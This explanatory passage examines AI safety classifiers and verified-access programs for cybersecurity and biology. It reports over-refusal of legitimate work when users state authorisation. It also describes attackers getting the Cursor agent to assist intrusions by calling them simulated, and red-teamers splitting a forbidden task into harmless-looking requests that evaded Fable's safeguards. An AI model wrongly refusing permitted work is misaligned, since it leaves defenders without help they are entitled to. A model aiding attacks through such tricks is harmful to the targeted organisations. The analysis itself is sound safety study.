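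Saying that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. When the researchers removed such statements from refused prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell sees this as a failure to recognise legitimate work, but the claim is weak evidence because an attacker can make it too. In August 2026, according to Mediasat, hackers got the coding agent Cursor to help them attack seven companies by telling it that the intrusion was simulated. If 30% of attackers claimed authorisation and only 10% of defenders did, the claim would triple the odds that the user was an attacker. The researchers did not measure those shares, so the study cannot show whether the extra refusals were justified.

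Safeguards can also miss forbidden tasks, as Trajectory Labs found when Anthropic hired it to attack those of Fable 5.1. In ten sessions, the testers split a forbidden task into requests that were each defensive or educational, and Fable answered them without detecting the overall aim. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four needed help from a weaker model. No threshold on single requests would stop this approach without also blocking the same questions from defenders and students.

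### Verified access and its burdens

Campbell recommends that authorisation reach the system as a separate signal instead of as words in the prompt. Verified access does this by checking who people are before they use the model. This vetting also changes the base rate. Suppose it reduces harmful requests from one in 6,000 to one in 60,000. A score of 0.99 then means a 0.16% probability of harm instead of 1.6%, so a system with a 1% threshold would let the request through. Professionals also lose more from a false positive, which raises the appropriate threshold further. But someone who steals an account with fewer safeguards could do more damage, so the operator has to keep checking how people use their access.

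Anthropic runs two such schemes. The Cyber Verification Program at first gave vetted defenders reduced safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic announced that it was expanding the program to three tiers of access, which now include Mythos (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, relaxes the biology safeguards but keeps the others. By November, organisations in both fields could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

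Applicants bear some of the burden, since they have to pass vetting and Anthropic by default keeps their Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days. The stored data help Anthropic detect attacks spread over many requests, but they are a problem for organisations with confidential work. Anthropic has developed an alternative that stores the data on the customer's own systems. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic was prioritising organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements as it expanded Mythos access. A hospital with a large security team can meet these demands more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software.

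People without verified access have fewer remedies. They can edit a blocked message and try again, continue with Opus or send feedback. Anthropic uses reports of mistaken blocks to improve the classifiers, which helps later users more than the person whose work has stopped. A mistaken block can also cost money. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-model classifiers block before any answer begins, to make coordinated attacks on the classifiers more expensive. It says these classifiers had its lowest false positive rates as of September. It does not charge for requests its cybersecurity classifiers block at that stage.

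OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Verification can reduce false positives for defenders who are accepted, but those who are rejected face the same thresholds as anonymous users.
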